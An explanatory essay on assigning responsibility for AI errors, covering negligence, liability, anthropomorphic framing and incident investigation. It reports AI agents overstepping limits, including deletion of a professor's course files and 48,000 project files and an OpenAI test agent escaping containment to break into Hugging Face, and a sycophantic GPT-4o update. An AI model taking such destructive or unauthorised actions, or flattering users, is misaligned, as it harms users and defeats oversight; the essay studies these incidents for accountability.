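# Who Answers for an AI Error: Opaque Models, Overlooked Human Negligence and the Assignment of Responsibility

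## What it means to hold someone responsible for an AI error

Responsibility for AI errors, a subject in ethics and law, concerns who should answer when an AI system contributes to harm, for example through a wrong diagnosis, a collision or false legal advice from a chatbot. Philosophers, lawyers and safety engineers all work on it, and they use the word "responsible" for several different things. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and the dominant view in philosophy is that such systems are not moral agents, as Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. The question is therefore which people or organisations should answer for the harm.

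In a hypothetical case, a walk-in clinic licenses an AI tool from a software company to triage patients, or sort them by how urgently they need care. A woman comes in with nausea and pain in her upper back. The receptionist types her symptoms, age and blood pressure into the tool, which rates the case as low urgency and recommends rest at home. A nurse, whose job is to check each recommendation, signs off on it, and the patient leaves. She is having a heart attack, which she survives with permanent damage to her heart.

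Legal and medical experts warn that AI systems can misjudge the severity of a case without the attending doctor's knowledge, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). A case similar to that of the imaginary clinic has already reached the courts. According to the court's opinion, available on the legal website Justia, an Alabama clinic called Isaac Health screened patients' hearts with a program licensed from a Texas company, HeartWise. Justia's *Alabama Supreme Court Opinion Summaries* reports that Josh Sampson's echocardiogram data fell within the "normal" range and that, according to his mother, the nurse practitioner never told him he needed further tests. He collapsed at home on October 5, 2015 and died that day of an arrhythmia, which a private autopsy traced to a congenital heart condition. The suit that followed named the clinic, HeartWise and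 the doctors. Bettelheim reports that the software developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That clause does not settle whether the software contributed to the death, or whether anyone at the company did wrong.

### The roles

The software company in the example is the developer, the organisation that builds or trains the AI system. The clinic is the deployer, which puts the system to use in its own work or offers it to customers. The receptionist is the user, who gives the system its instructions in a particular case. The nurse is the supervisor, whose job is to check the output or stop it. In a smaller clinic, one nurse might be both user and supervisor.

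Real supply chains are often longer. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, published a legal statement on non-deliberate AI harms under English private law. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, by Whittaker, a member of the taskforce's expert group, summarises the taskforce's list of parties, which includes data providers, developers of general-purpose "foundation" models, developers of particular applications, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. The triage company may have built its tool on another firm's model, in which case there are two developers to consider.

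Each role brings tasks and duties. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this role-responsibility, and Porter and colleagues include it among four senses of responsibility, alongside causal responsibility, moral responsibility and legal liability. They consider a role badly assigned if its description is vague, it does not suit the context, nobody could practically perform it, or it conflicts with the person's other duties. A nurse with a formal checking duty but only twenty seconds per patient may be unable to fulfil it. An AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties.

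### Four questions about one injury

The patient, or anyone investigating on her behalf, will want to know who caused the harm, who is culpable, who must explain it and who must pay.

Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By this test, almost everyone in the story caused the patient to go untreated. Given that she was already having a heart attack, the low rating, the nurse's signature and the clinic's rule that a signed recommendation sends the patient home were together enough to leave her untreated. Without the signature, the remaining conditions would not have been enough, so the signature was a cause. For the same reason, so were the rating and the developer's decision to release that version of the tool. The tool itself was also a cause, as a power cut might have been. A test this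 broad cannot establish blame, but the word "cause" is often taken to imply it. NHS England, which oversees the English health service, has advised people who investigate patient-safety incidents not to use the word at all. Porter and colleagues reply that causing a harm is only one of the conditions for blame or liability, and that remembering this should keep the worry in proportion.

Culpability, which means deserving blame, requires more. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) traces two conditions back to Aristotle: the person had sufficient control over the action and knew what they were doing. Porter and colleagues set similar conditions and add that the person could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. For blame, they also require that the person fell short of a moral duty or of the care and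 respect that people expect of one another. A nurse who noticed that the patient was sweating and grey but signed anyway probably meets all these conditions, while a nurse whose screen showed the rating but none of the readings behind it may not. If the developer's managers had test results showing that the tool underrates heart attacks in women and withheld those results from the clinic, they are culpable even though they never met the patient.

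The duty to explain is allocated differently again. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, describes accountability as a relation in which one party accounts to another for some state of affairs, by some standard. The developer accounts to the clinic under the terms of the licence, and the nurse accounts to his employer under the terms of his job. Lechterman, following the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, calls this agent accountability, which is owed to whoever delegated the task. The kind that matters to an injured person is forensic accountability, which rests on general moral and legal standards that apply without any contract. People who have different kinds in mind misunderstand each other. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions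 affect. Similarly, a developer could send the clinic a flawless report every month without explaining anything to the patient. Coeckelbergh's argument for explainable AI starts from the patient's position, since it holds that those who act or decide with the help of AI owe reasons to the people affected.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone must be to blame before they owe an explanation. On one prominent view that Lechterman reports, nobody is accountable for a thing without also being responsible for it. The computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum holds instead that a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a technological artefact did. Ordinary practice seems to support Nissenbaum's view. A clinic that chose its tool with care would still be expected to tell the patient what happened, and saying that the software did it would not be much of an answer. "Answerability"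 is a useful name for this duty to explain and justify, which can exist without culpability. "Accountability" can then cover explanation, blame and payment together. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders use the word more loosely, arguing that an AI system can be accountable because people can modify or delete it as a sanction. Deleting a triage tool might well protect later patients, but it would not give the patient already affected an explanation or compensation.

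Liability, a legal duty to compensate or be punished, determines who pays, and the party that pays need not be the one that did wrong. If the clinic belonged to an English NHS trust, a public body that provides health care, the trust would owe the patient a "non-delegable" duty, meaning that it could give the work to others but would keep the legal duty. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, gives the taskforce's example of a trust that buys a diagnostic tool and cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect was the developer's fault. The trust may then seek a contribution from the party at fault, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) explains.

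In most US states, too, health care providers are the liable party when something goes wrong with an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, quoted in Tanner's (2026) *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*. In November 2026, Bettelheim reports, the American Medical Association, the country's largest physicians' group, called for laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended. It would move responsibility to manufacturers and vendors, and possibly to health systems that make a tool compulsory. An AMA issue brief described in Vaidya's (2026) *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. Both the AMA and hospitals have an obvious interest in the outcome, and Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors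 to monitor how the systems perform.

Porter and colleagues list causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability, whereas *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, allows that one can be "vicariously responsible without causal contribution". The two are compatible because somebody must have caused the harm, but not necessarily the party that pays. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for a wrong that an employee committed.

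In the version where the developer hid its test results, the causes are spread across the whole chain, but the blame falls on a few managers at the software company. The clinic and its nurse owe the patient an explanation, and the body that runs the clinic pays first. Small changes to the facts would change only some of these answers. If the developer had sent the clinic a warning and a clinic manager had filed it unread, much of the blame would move to that manager, but the clinic would still owe the explanation. If nobody could have known of the weakness, perhaps nobody would be to blame. The clinic would still owe the patient an explanation, and whether anyone owed her money would depend on whether the law required proof of carelessness.

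### Errors that nobody wrote

Many current AI systems could plausibly have a weakness that nobody could have known about, because they are black-box models. Anyone with access can see the inputs and outputs, but nobody can read the reasons for a given output from the model's workings. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rule, for instance that chest pain in a patient over fifty counts as urgent, and an investigator can find the line and ask who wrote it. The developers of a learned model instead write a training procedure, which adjusts the model's numerical settings until its outputs better match a large store of examples, here perhaps the records of past patients and their eventual diagnoses. How the model treats nausea and back pain depends on the combined effect of a vast number of these settings. What they mean, and why training arrived at them, "may be virtually unknowable",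 in Lechterman's words. Trade secrecy can also hide a model's workings.

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2024 to advise people on starting and running businesses, and it told owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. Farrar (2026) notes in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that nobody at City Hall had written code instructing it to give that answer. But people still choose the training data, run the tests and decide on the release. Mandagere reports that the UK taskforce expects inquiries into reasonable care to concentrate on what the developers fed into the system and how they tested its output.

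### Negligence and strict liability

Where no contract covers the harm, the main legal route in England is negligence, which is harm caused by failing to take the care that a reasonable person or firm in that position would take. Whittaker and Porter and colleagues give its elements in slightly different words, but they come to this:

- Duty: the defendant owed the patient reasonable care.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or firm in the same position would have taken.
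- Factual cause: without the breach, the patient would probably have escaped the injury.
- Foreseeability: a reasonable person in the defendant's place could have foreseen harm of this kind.
- Damage: the patient suffered a loss for which the law gives compensation.

A claim needs all five. The law firm Clyde & Co, in its *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), describes a difficult case in which the clinician reasonably relied on the tool but the output was wrong. The clinician has not breached their duty, so the claim against them fails, and the patient has to consider a claim against whoever developed or supplied the tool. That claim may fail too. Mandagere writes that a negligence claim may not succeed if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the tool failed.

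Under a strict product-liability rule, the patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. She does not have to prove carelessness, and the maker's care is not in itself a defence. Whether such a rule covers the triage tool depends on where the clinic is. The British statute applies to tangible goods, so Clyde & Co thinks it might cover radiology equipment with AI inside it but probably not a chatbot. Software that the clinic licenses looks more like the chatbot. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expands "product" to include software and AI systems, as Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior English judge who chairs the taskforce, explained in an August 2026 lecture, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*. A patient in London might therefore have to prove carelessness when a patient in Paris harmed by the same error would not.

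### The order of inquiry

An accountability gap exists when harm has occurred and no one can compel anybody to explain it, bear blame for it or pay for it. A gap might arise because the people involved lacked the control or knowledge that blame requires. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this narrower worry the responsibility gap. An accountability gap might also arise because the parties disagree about who owes an explanation to whom, or because the model is too opaque for them to give one.

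To find out whether the clinic's patient faces such a gap, an investigator has to work in a certain order. The first task is to describe the event without assigning blame, which is hard when everyone says that "the AI" sent her home. The investigator then establishes, as far as possible, why the tool gave a low rating, and examines the human decisions behind it: the choice of data, the purchase, the warnings and the staffing of the desk. The nurse needs separate attention because he stood closest to the harm and is the easiest person to accuse. Moral blame can wait until those facts are in. The legal questions follow: whether the patient can prove that someone was negligent, whether the law treats the tool's output as the clinic's own act, and whether the maker is liable without proof of fault. Dividing the loss comes last because at least one party must first owe it.

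## Describing the error: what changes when the AI is spoken of as a person

Most people would probably sum up what happened to the clinic's patient as "The AI sent her home." This is anthropomorphic framing, which describes an AI system as if it were a person who decides, lies, panics or apologises. The summary is short and easy to remember, but it leaves out the nurse who signed the recommendation, the clinic that treated a signature as enough to send the patient away, and the company that released the tool.

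*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines a description as anthropomorphic if its verb strongly suggests human activity, or if it presents the AI as acting by itself when the AI could be described as a tool that people use. "AI is crafting content" meets both criteria, and a non-anthropomorphic alternative is "AI is being used to produce content."

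Such language could move blame in several ways. The subject of a verb like "decide" is normally someone with a mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, give the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", where the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker and encourages readers to presume that it speaks intentionally. That presumption matters because people judge a harm partly by what they think the wrongdoer meant to do. Naming the AI as the agent also completes the sentence without mentioning the person who granted access or skipped a check, so the reader has no particular reason to ask about them.

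Some people benefit from that omission. In 2020, only 7 of more than 1,300 doctors in training at Stanford Medical Center were on the list to get a first dose of the COVID-19 vaccine, while some administrators and remote workers were included. The centre's leaders apologised and attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms". In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) uses the case to argue that AI makes a convenient scapegoat because it does not face the consequences that a blamed person would.

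Experts use this language too. For *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analyzed abstracts of computer science papers on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They used a program to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it" in place of the system's name. The estimated share of abstracts with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" fit better rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024.

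### Rewriting a headline

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had Anthropic's AI system Claude update the page numbers in his course notes. Claude deleted a year of constitutional law lectures and his current syllabus. The Tom's Hardware story, headlined *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, reported that Claude "accidentally" deleted the files. It closed with the quotation "I deleted your files through my own carelessness", attributed to a "humbled agent".

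"Rogue" suggests disobedience, which "accidentally" contradicts. "Humbled" attributes feelings to the software. Baude appears only as the victim, although he was also the user and, if anyone was checking the work, the supervisor. *Чикагский профессор рассказал, как его подставила нейросеть Claude* (Карпенко, 2026) quotes, in Russian translation, a post in which Baude wrote that the deletion happened while he was at lunch. He recovered everything. According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), that was possible only because the file-storage service Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them. Tom's Hardware mentioned the recovery in the line below the headline.

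A version that names the people and the backup might read:

> A law professor gives Claude access to his course files and goes to lunch. The software deletes a year of notes, which he restores from Dropbox.

This version is duller, but readers with similar files can learn from it what to check right away. It also exposes a question that the original obscures. Claude could delete the notes, so its access must have covered deletion as well as editing. Did Baude approve that himself, or did the product's default settings include it? If he approved it after a clear warning, the inquiry turns to him as the user. If the default settings allowed it without his approval, the inquiry turns to Anthropic, the developer. A full incident report should answer this question in its first paragraph.

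Naming Baude does not accuse him of anything. People buy software agents to do dull jobs unattended, and he published the story to warn others. Whether he or Anthropic took too little care is a separate question, and readers cannot answer it from a sentence in which Claude is the only actor.

### Why the apology is not evidence of the cause

The apparent confession quoted in the headline is text that a language model generated, piece by piece, as a likely continuation of the conversation so far. When that conversation includes a record of deleted files and a user who has lost a year's work, an apology is a very likely continuation. Freire and colleagues point out that first-person or emotional wording does not establish that anyone is there to feel the emotion. They report a proposal by Murray Shanahan and colleagues to treat such dialogue as role-play.

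Baude could check the first claim in the message, "I deleted your files", against the computer's records and the empty folder. It may well be reliable, because the commands an agent has run are usually part of the text from which it generates its next message. The second claim, "through my own carelessness", is an explanation of why the deletion happened. Carelessness means failing to give attention that one could have given. No log entry would correspond to that, and the model could have generated the same sentence if the real cause had been an ambiguous instruction, an odd folder structure or a fault in the software that connects the model to the disk.

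Cross reports a case from September 2026 in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to change only a test copy. Cross attributes the deletion to a Windows directory junction, a folder that is really a link to another location, because of which Claude got wrong where the test copy ended. This is a real explanation because an engineer can look for junctions and a developer can make its product stop at them, whereas neither can do much with "carelessness".

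The reply in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* was even shorter, just "Sorry, typo". The tool had treated a developer's home directory as a temporary backup and wiped it. The generated command may have contained a wrong character, but someone would have to read the command to find out.

An apology from Anthropic would differ from one generated by an AI because a company can investigate, explain what it found, change the product and pay for the loss. A generated apology commits nobody to any of this, and it may lead the injured person to think that someone has already accepted responsibility.

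### Testing whether the wording moves blame

Hou and colleagues tested whether anthropomorphic framing has the effects described so far. Between January and May 2026 they recruited US residents with no background in computer science, and they kept 815 of 900 responses after excluding people who did badly on a reading test. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages of articles, either about large language models or about recommendation systems, which suggest films and products. Each set of articles came in two versions with the same content. The anthropomorphic version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version had "the mechanisms behind them".

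Before reading, the participants judged six short cases of harm. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives a wrong answer about allergies and a customer has a life-threatening reaction. For each case, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3). After reading, they did the same for six new, similar cases. The researchers then compared how much the average ranks had changed in each group.

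They reported the answer as a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor for no effect = P(data, if wording has no effect) / P(data, if wording has an effect)

A factor of 6 means that the data are six times as probable if the wording makes no difference. By the convention that Hou and colleagues follow, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence, a factor above 10 is strong, and anything between a third and 3 is inconclusive. For the responsibility rankings, the factors in favour of no effect were:

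| Party ranked | Both technologies combined | Language models only | Recommendation systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 6.67 | 2.64 | 1.55 |
| Developer or deployer | 6.36 | 4.91 | 3.63 |
| AI system | 7.32 | 2.82 | 4.33 |

When the technologies are combined, the results favour no effect for all three parties. The same is true of 12 of the study's 13 measures, which also covered opinions on subjects such as job losses, safety testing and loss of control. The remaining measure was inconclusive. The results for language models alone are weaker, though most incident reports now concern these systems. There the AI's average rank went from 2.17 to 2.19 among people who read the anthropomorphic version, and from 2.18 to 2.25 among those who read the plain one. The plain text may have made the AI seem slightly less responsible, as critics of anthropomorphic language would predict, but a gap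 this small could easily be chance.

This is the best direct test of the claim, and anyone who says that headlines about "rogue" AI shift blame away from companies needs to address it. It has limits, several of which Hou and colleagues acknowledge. The participants were Americans on a paid survey site who read for a single session, and meeting such language every day for years could have a larger effect. The sample could also have been too small to detect a very small effect. The results also depend on the effect size the researchers assumed. When they repeated the analysis assuming that any effect would be about half as large, every responsibility result for the separate technologies became inconclusive.

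Another weakness is that the responsibility rankings may not respond to any text at all. To check that one session of reading can change opinions, the researchers gave 97 other participants articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They came away with a much worse opinion of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change) and less faith in safety testing (36.87). Their responsibility rankings did not clearly change. The evidence favoured no change for the user and for the developer or deployer, and it was inconclusive for the AI.

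The experiment also differs from reading a headline. Participants read general articles about a technology and then judged unrelated cases that were worded the same for everyone, whereas a headline about a deleted syllabus frames the event the reader is judging.

### Studies in which blame did move

Earlier experiments mostly gave the AI a character or a more independent role, and some found a shift in blame. Joo ran three studies in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In the first, 180 participants read scenarios based on real events and divided responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. They assigned the AI 7.78% on average. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one, but this correlation does not show that perceiving a mind caused the blame.

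In Joo's third study, 101 participants read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some read a version that called it only "the AI" or "the algorithm", while others read one that called it Tony and described it as a fun-loving guitar player with "situational awareness" who could make intentional decisions. Participants assigned 10.20% of the blame to Tony and 5.82% to the nameless AI. The company's share was 23.20% when the AI was Tony, compared with 29.46% when it was nameless.

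Both differences pass the usual 5% threshold only narrowly, and only because Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in the predicted direction alone. The shares also had to add up to 100%, so any extra blame for Tony had to reduce someone else's share. In the second study, 163 participants rated each party separately on a seven-point scale. An AI with a name, a dog and a favourite film again attracted more blame than one without (3.03 against 2.36). The company's rating was also slightly higher when the AI was humanised (6.04 against 5.63), though chance could explain that difference. The evidence that people blame a humanised AI more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they blame its maker less.

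*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) found that describing an AI as an artist shifted responsibility from one person to another. The study was inspired by *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that the Paris art collective Obvious made with a machine-learning program and sold at Christie's in 2018 for $432,500. Christie's advertised it as "not the product of a human mind". Robbie Barrat, a young programmer whose code Obvious had apparently reused, received none of the money. In the experiment, about 320 participants read a similar story that described the AI as either an artist's tool or an artist itself. When the AI was described as an artist, participants held the AI and the technologist who had written the learning algorithm more responsible, and the human artist less. They divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans in the same pattern.

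If the result carries over to the clinic, calling the triage tool an agent would reduce the blame placed on the clinic and its staff and increase the developer's. That is roughly the reverse of what Joo found for the company, so anthropomorphic language may not always protect the makers of AI. Epstein and colleagues also acknowledge that their two stories differed both in how they described the AI and in what it appeared to do, and that they could not separate the effects of these differences.

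*Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) used seven events from the news, including a beauty contest in which an AI judge picked mostly light-skinned winners. The study varied whether the outcome was a moral violation and whether participants received information about the algorithm. A violation made the AI seem more in the wrong, but not the organisation, the programmer or the users. Only 43.5% of the people who read about a violation, however, were sure there had been one. Participants who perceived more of a mind in the AI also judged it more harshly, though this too was a correlation. Information about the algorithm marginally strengthened the impression of a mind, although one might expect the opposite.

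### Describing, designing and perceiving

These results conflict less than they seem to, because "anthropomorphism" can mean describing a system in human terms, designing it to seem human, or perceiving a mind in it. Freire and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Hou and colleagues varied only the description, while research on robots has dealt mostly with design. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) cites one experiment in which people blamed a human-like robot for a failed task more than a machine-like one. In another experiment it cites, people gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when the autonomous behaviour had not directly contributed to the result.

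Joo's main variable was how much of a mind participants perceived in the AI. The story about Tony raised their ratings from 2.14 to 2.98 on a seven-point scale, and blame rose with them. Hou and colleagues did not measure perceived mind, so nobody knows whether their anthropomorphic articles changed it. Almost nine in ten of their participants had used a chatbot, and a few verbs in an article may add little to the impression people already have. If so, perceiving a mind in an AI could raise blame even though ordinary wording does almost nothing to create that perception. The link between perceived mind and blame may not be strong either, since a study of mock jurors found only a weak correlation between anthropomorphism and blaming the AI.

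The measurements differ too. In Joo's third study, the AI had the smallest average share of the five parties whether or not it was called Tony. Ranking the averages would have put it last both times and would not have shown the change in its share.

None of these experiments compared two reports of the same incident that differed only in their verbs, so the effect of a headline like the one about Baude is uncertain. I don't think the evidence is strong enough to claim that such headlines regularly let people escape blame.

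Describing the AI as a person leaves out facts, which is a better reason to avoid it than any effect on readers' sense of blame. An investigator learns less from "the AI decided" than from "under the clinic's rule, she was sent home once the nurse had signed".

### When agent language is accurate

Removing every trace of agency can also mislead. One way Hou and colleagues produced plain text was to change "the model performs a task" to "the model is used to perform a task". The same edit applied to Baude's case gives "Baude used Claude to delete his notes", which is false. He asked for new page numbers, and the software generated and ran a deletion that nobody had requested. When a system works through many steps without a person approving each one, "Claude deleted the files" may be the most accurate short sentence.

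Agent language can also help with prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because this is the easiest way to anticipate its behaviour. In his example, which Freire and colleagues retell, it is more practical to suppose that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen than to trace its calculations, and supposing this doesn't require believing that the program has a mind. Similarly, if someone deciding how much access to give an AI agent thinks of it as pursuing a goal, they may foresee that it will try another route when the obvious one fails.

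Blander wording can hide that capability. "A file error occurred during renumbering" avoids anthropomorphism, but it is worse than the Tom's Hardware headline because readers would not learn from it that the software could wipe out a year's work unaided. Ibrahim and Cheng think researchers rely too much on human comparisons, but still recommend using them alongside other approaches. Freire and colleagues offer the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits. The term does not imply that the system is morally responsible, let alone a legal person.

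A workable compromise is to keep verbs that describe operations and drop those that describe feelings or conscience. Investigators can confirm from logs that a system deleted, sent or selected something, but not that it panicked or felt sorry. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) makes a related distinction between functional and moral faults, and notes that people sometimes turn a functional fault into a moral one by reading a missing response as a refusal. "Planned" is a harder case, but it seems fair if the system wrote out a list of steps and then carried them out, and the incident report can include the list.

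### A test for incident descriptions

Writers and readers can test an account of an AI error by checking whether every verb of decision, such as "choose", "approve", "allow", "release" or "ignore", has a human or organisational subject where one exists. "The AI was given access" fails the test because somebody gave that access and the sentence doesn't say who. "There was a lack of oversight" also fails, because it turns a person's omission into a noun.

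The words "where one exists" prevent the opposite mistake of attributing a decision to someone who didn't make it. Without them, the test would allow "The developer decided that her case was not urgent," even though nobody at the company made any decision about this patient.

Applied to the clinic, the test turns "the AI sent her home" into something like this:

> The developer released a triage tool that later underrated the urgency of this patient's heart attack. The clinic licensed the tool and allowed staff to send patients home on a signed recommendation. The receptionist entered the patient's symptoms, age and blood pressure. The tool rated the case as low urgency. The nurse signed the recommendation, and the patient went home.

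This version contains no accusation, and everyone in it may have acted reasonably. But four of its five sentences name a person or an organisation that an investigator can question. The other sentence is about the tool. The investigator cannot rely on the tool to explain its own rating and has to find the reason some other way.

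## Reconstructing the cause when the model's workings cannot be read

An investigator who asks why the triage tool gave a low rating will probably hear that the tool is a black box. That can mean that nobody can interpret the model, the developer keeps its records secret, or several firms each hold part of the evidence. Chesterman points out in *AI's "Black Box" Problem* that courts have long dealt with trade secrets by ordering disclosure and with complicated systems by calling experts, so only models that are opaque by nature are new to them.

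These obstacles weaken different parts of a negligence claim. An uninterpretable model mainly makes foreseeability harder to prove, because the developer can argue that no reasonable firm would have predicted a low rating for this combination of symptoms. Secrecy mainly makes breach harder to prove. Whether the developer took reasonable care depends on what it tested, what it found and which complaints it received, and a patient outside the company cannot learn any of this.

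Scattered evidence makes causation especially hard to prove. The clinic knows what the receptionist typed, and the developer knows which version of the tool was running. If the developer built on another firm's model, that firm may have added its own instructions. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that every organisation in such a chain can add a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany each request), and that deployers and users often don't know what the others have added. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a risk can also arise from the way several firms' technologies interact and stay hidden until a customer uses the system. Until someone combines this evidence, nobody can say whether the patient would have received a different rating if one of the firms had acted differently.

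### Bathaee's argument

Legal discussion usually starts with Bathaee's (2018) argument in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*. American courts test intent and causation with evidence about people, such as their testimony, emails and memos. A black-box model provides no similar evidence. Tests of intent fail because someone who cannot predict what a model will do can hardly intend the result. Bathaee argues that foreseeability tests fail too, because if even the creator of a model cannot foresee its effects, a reasonable person can't either.

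Bathaee illustrates the problem of causation with an investment fund that uses AI to choose companies to invest in. One company has lied about a sham research project. To win a fraud claim, the fund has to show that it relied on the lie. It can show that the model received financial figures that depended on the project, but the model may have given those figures no weight. Experts can at least rank the inputs roughly by importance if the model is what Bathaee calls a weak black box, but not if it is a strong one.

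The argument about foreseeability seems too broad. Only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, as Bathaee's own footnote acknowledges. The developer of a triage tool cannot know which patients the tool will underrate, but can foresee that it will underrate some heart attacks. The argument is stronger when the type of failure is new.

Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that calling AI "unexplainable" and "unpredictable" can mislead lawyers about whether existing rules work, when the main difficulty is that so many human actions lie between the technology and the harm. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024), in *Deconstructing Design Decisions*, add that in cases plainly about design, courts already examine how engineers designed a product and what they could have done differently. They think courts could do the same in negligence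 cases, but they also describe judges who didn't try. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a proprietary program for predicting reoffending without probing its design. Even if courts may have the power to overcome secrecy, as Chesterman says, they may not use it.

Bathaee's point about causation has held up better, and it suggests a remedy. An expert can change the inputs and observe the effect on the decision, but only if the fund has kept a snapshot of the model as it was on the day. Bathaee doubted that this would help much with a strong black box, but that looks too pessimistic, since an expert can test whether removing a fact changes the output without knowing how the model weighed it.

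### What to collect before testing anything

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out the records that an investigator needs. Adapted to the clinic, and with complaints added, the list looks like this:

- **Version and change log.** Did the developer update the tool between the clinic's own trials and the day of the visit?
- **Instructions.** What did each firm's system prompt tell the model to do with uncertain cases?
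- **Settings.** Which mode was on, how much randomness did the settings allow, and what was the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices?
- **Input data.** What exactly did the receptionist type, and what else did the tool retrieve?
- **Permissions and tools.** Could the tool open the patient's medical record, and did the attempt succeed?
- **Logs.** What passed between the model and the software around it, and at what time?
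- **Earlier complaints.** Had other clinics reported low ratings for similar patients?

Investigators can use records of this kind to identify a cause without interpreting the model. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in the system prompt, as Ezell and colleagues recount. A fault that comes from training can be harder to trace. A month earlier, an OpenAI update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and even OpenAI could say only that several changes to its training, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused this in combination.

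With good logs, investigators can reconstruct long sequences of events. In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 of the agent's actions. No person directed each step, but OpenAI had instructed the system to attempt advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse them and relied on containment that failed. The log of actions alone would not have revealed those choices, which is why *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) calls for organisations to preserve records of approvals, safeguards and accepted risks as well.

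Complaints deserve more attention than one might think. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. They also find no widely used system for recording near misses with AI. If a nurse at another clinic had noticed a similarly low rating and overruled it, the developer might have had no record to learn from.

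Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that companies often log the inputs and outputs of an AI service without recording the model's version, its configuration, or the prompt and documents it was given. The records may not last long either. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. An injured person's first letter should therefore ask every firm in the chain to preserve its records.

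Fuller logs also hold more information about people, and *Accountability Capture* (2025) warns that such records can be used for surveillance or corporate espionage. In the survey it reports, 41% of responses said the organisation recorded information about users of its algorithmic systems, and 29% said it recorded information about employees of other organisations. Only 9% mentioned others affected by the outcomes. The survey therefore suggests that firms may record the least about a patient, who never used the tool herself.

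### Running the same case again

Once investigators have the records, they can rerun the case with one factor changed. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, used this method on OpenAI's consumer health tool without access to its workings. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers submitted each in 16 variants that differed in the patient's race and sex, in obstacles to getting care, and in whether family or friends played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 emergency responses, the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, having family or friends play down the symptoms raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%.

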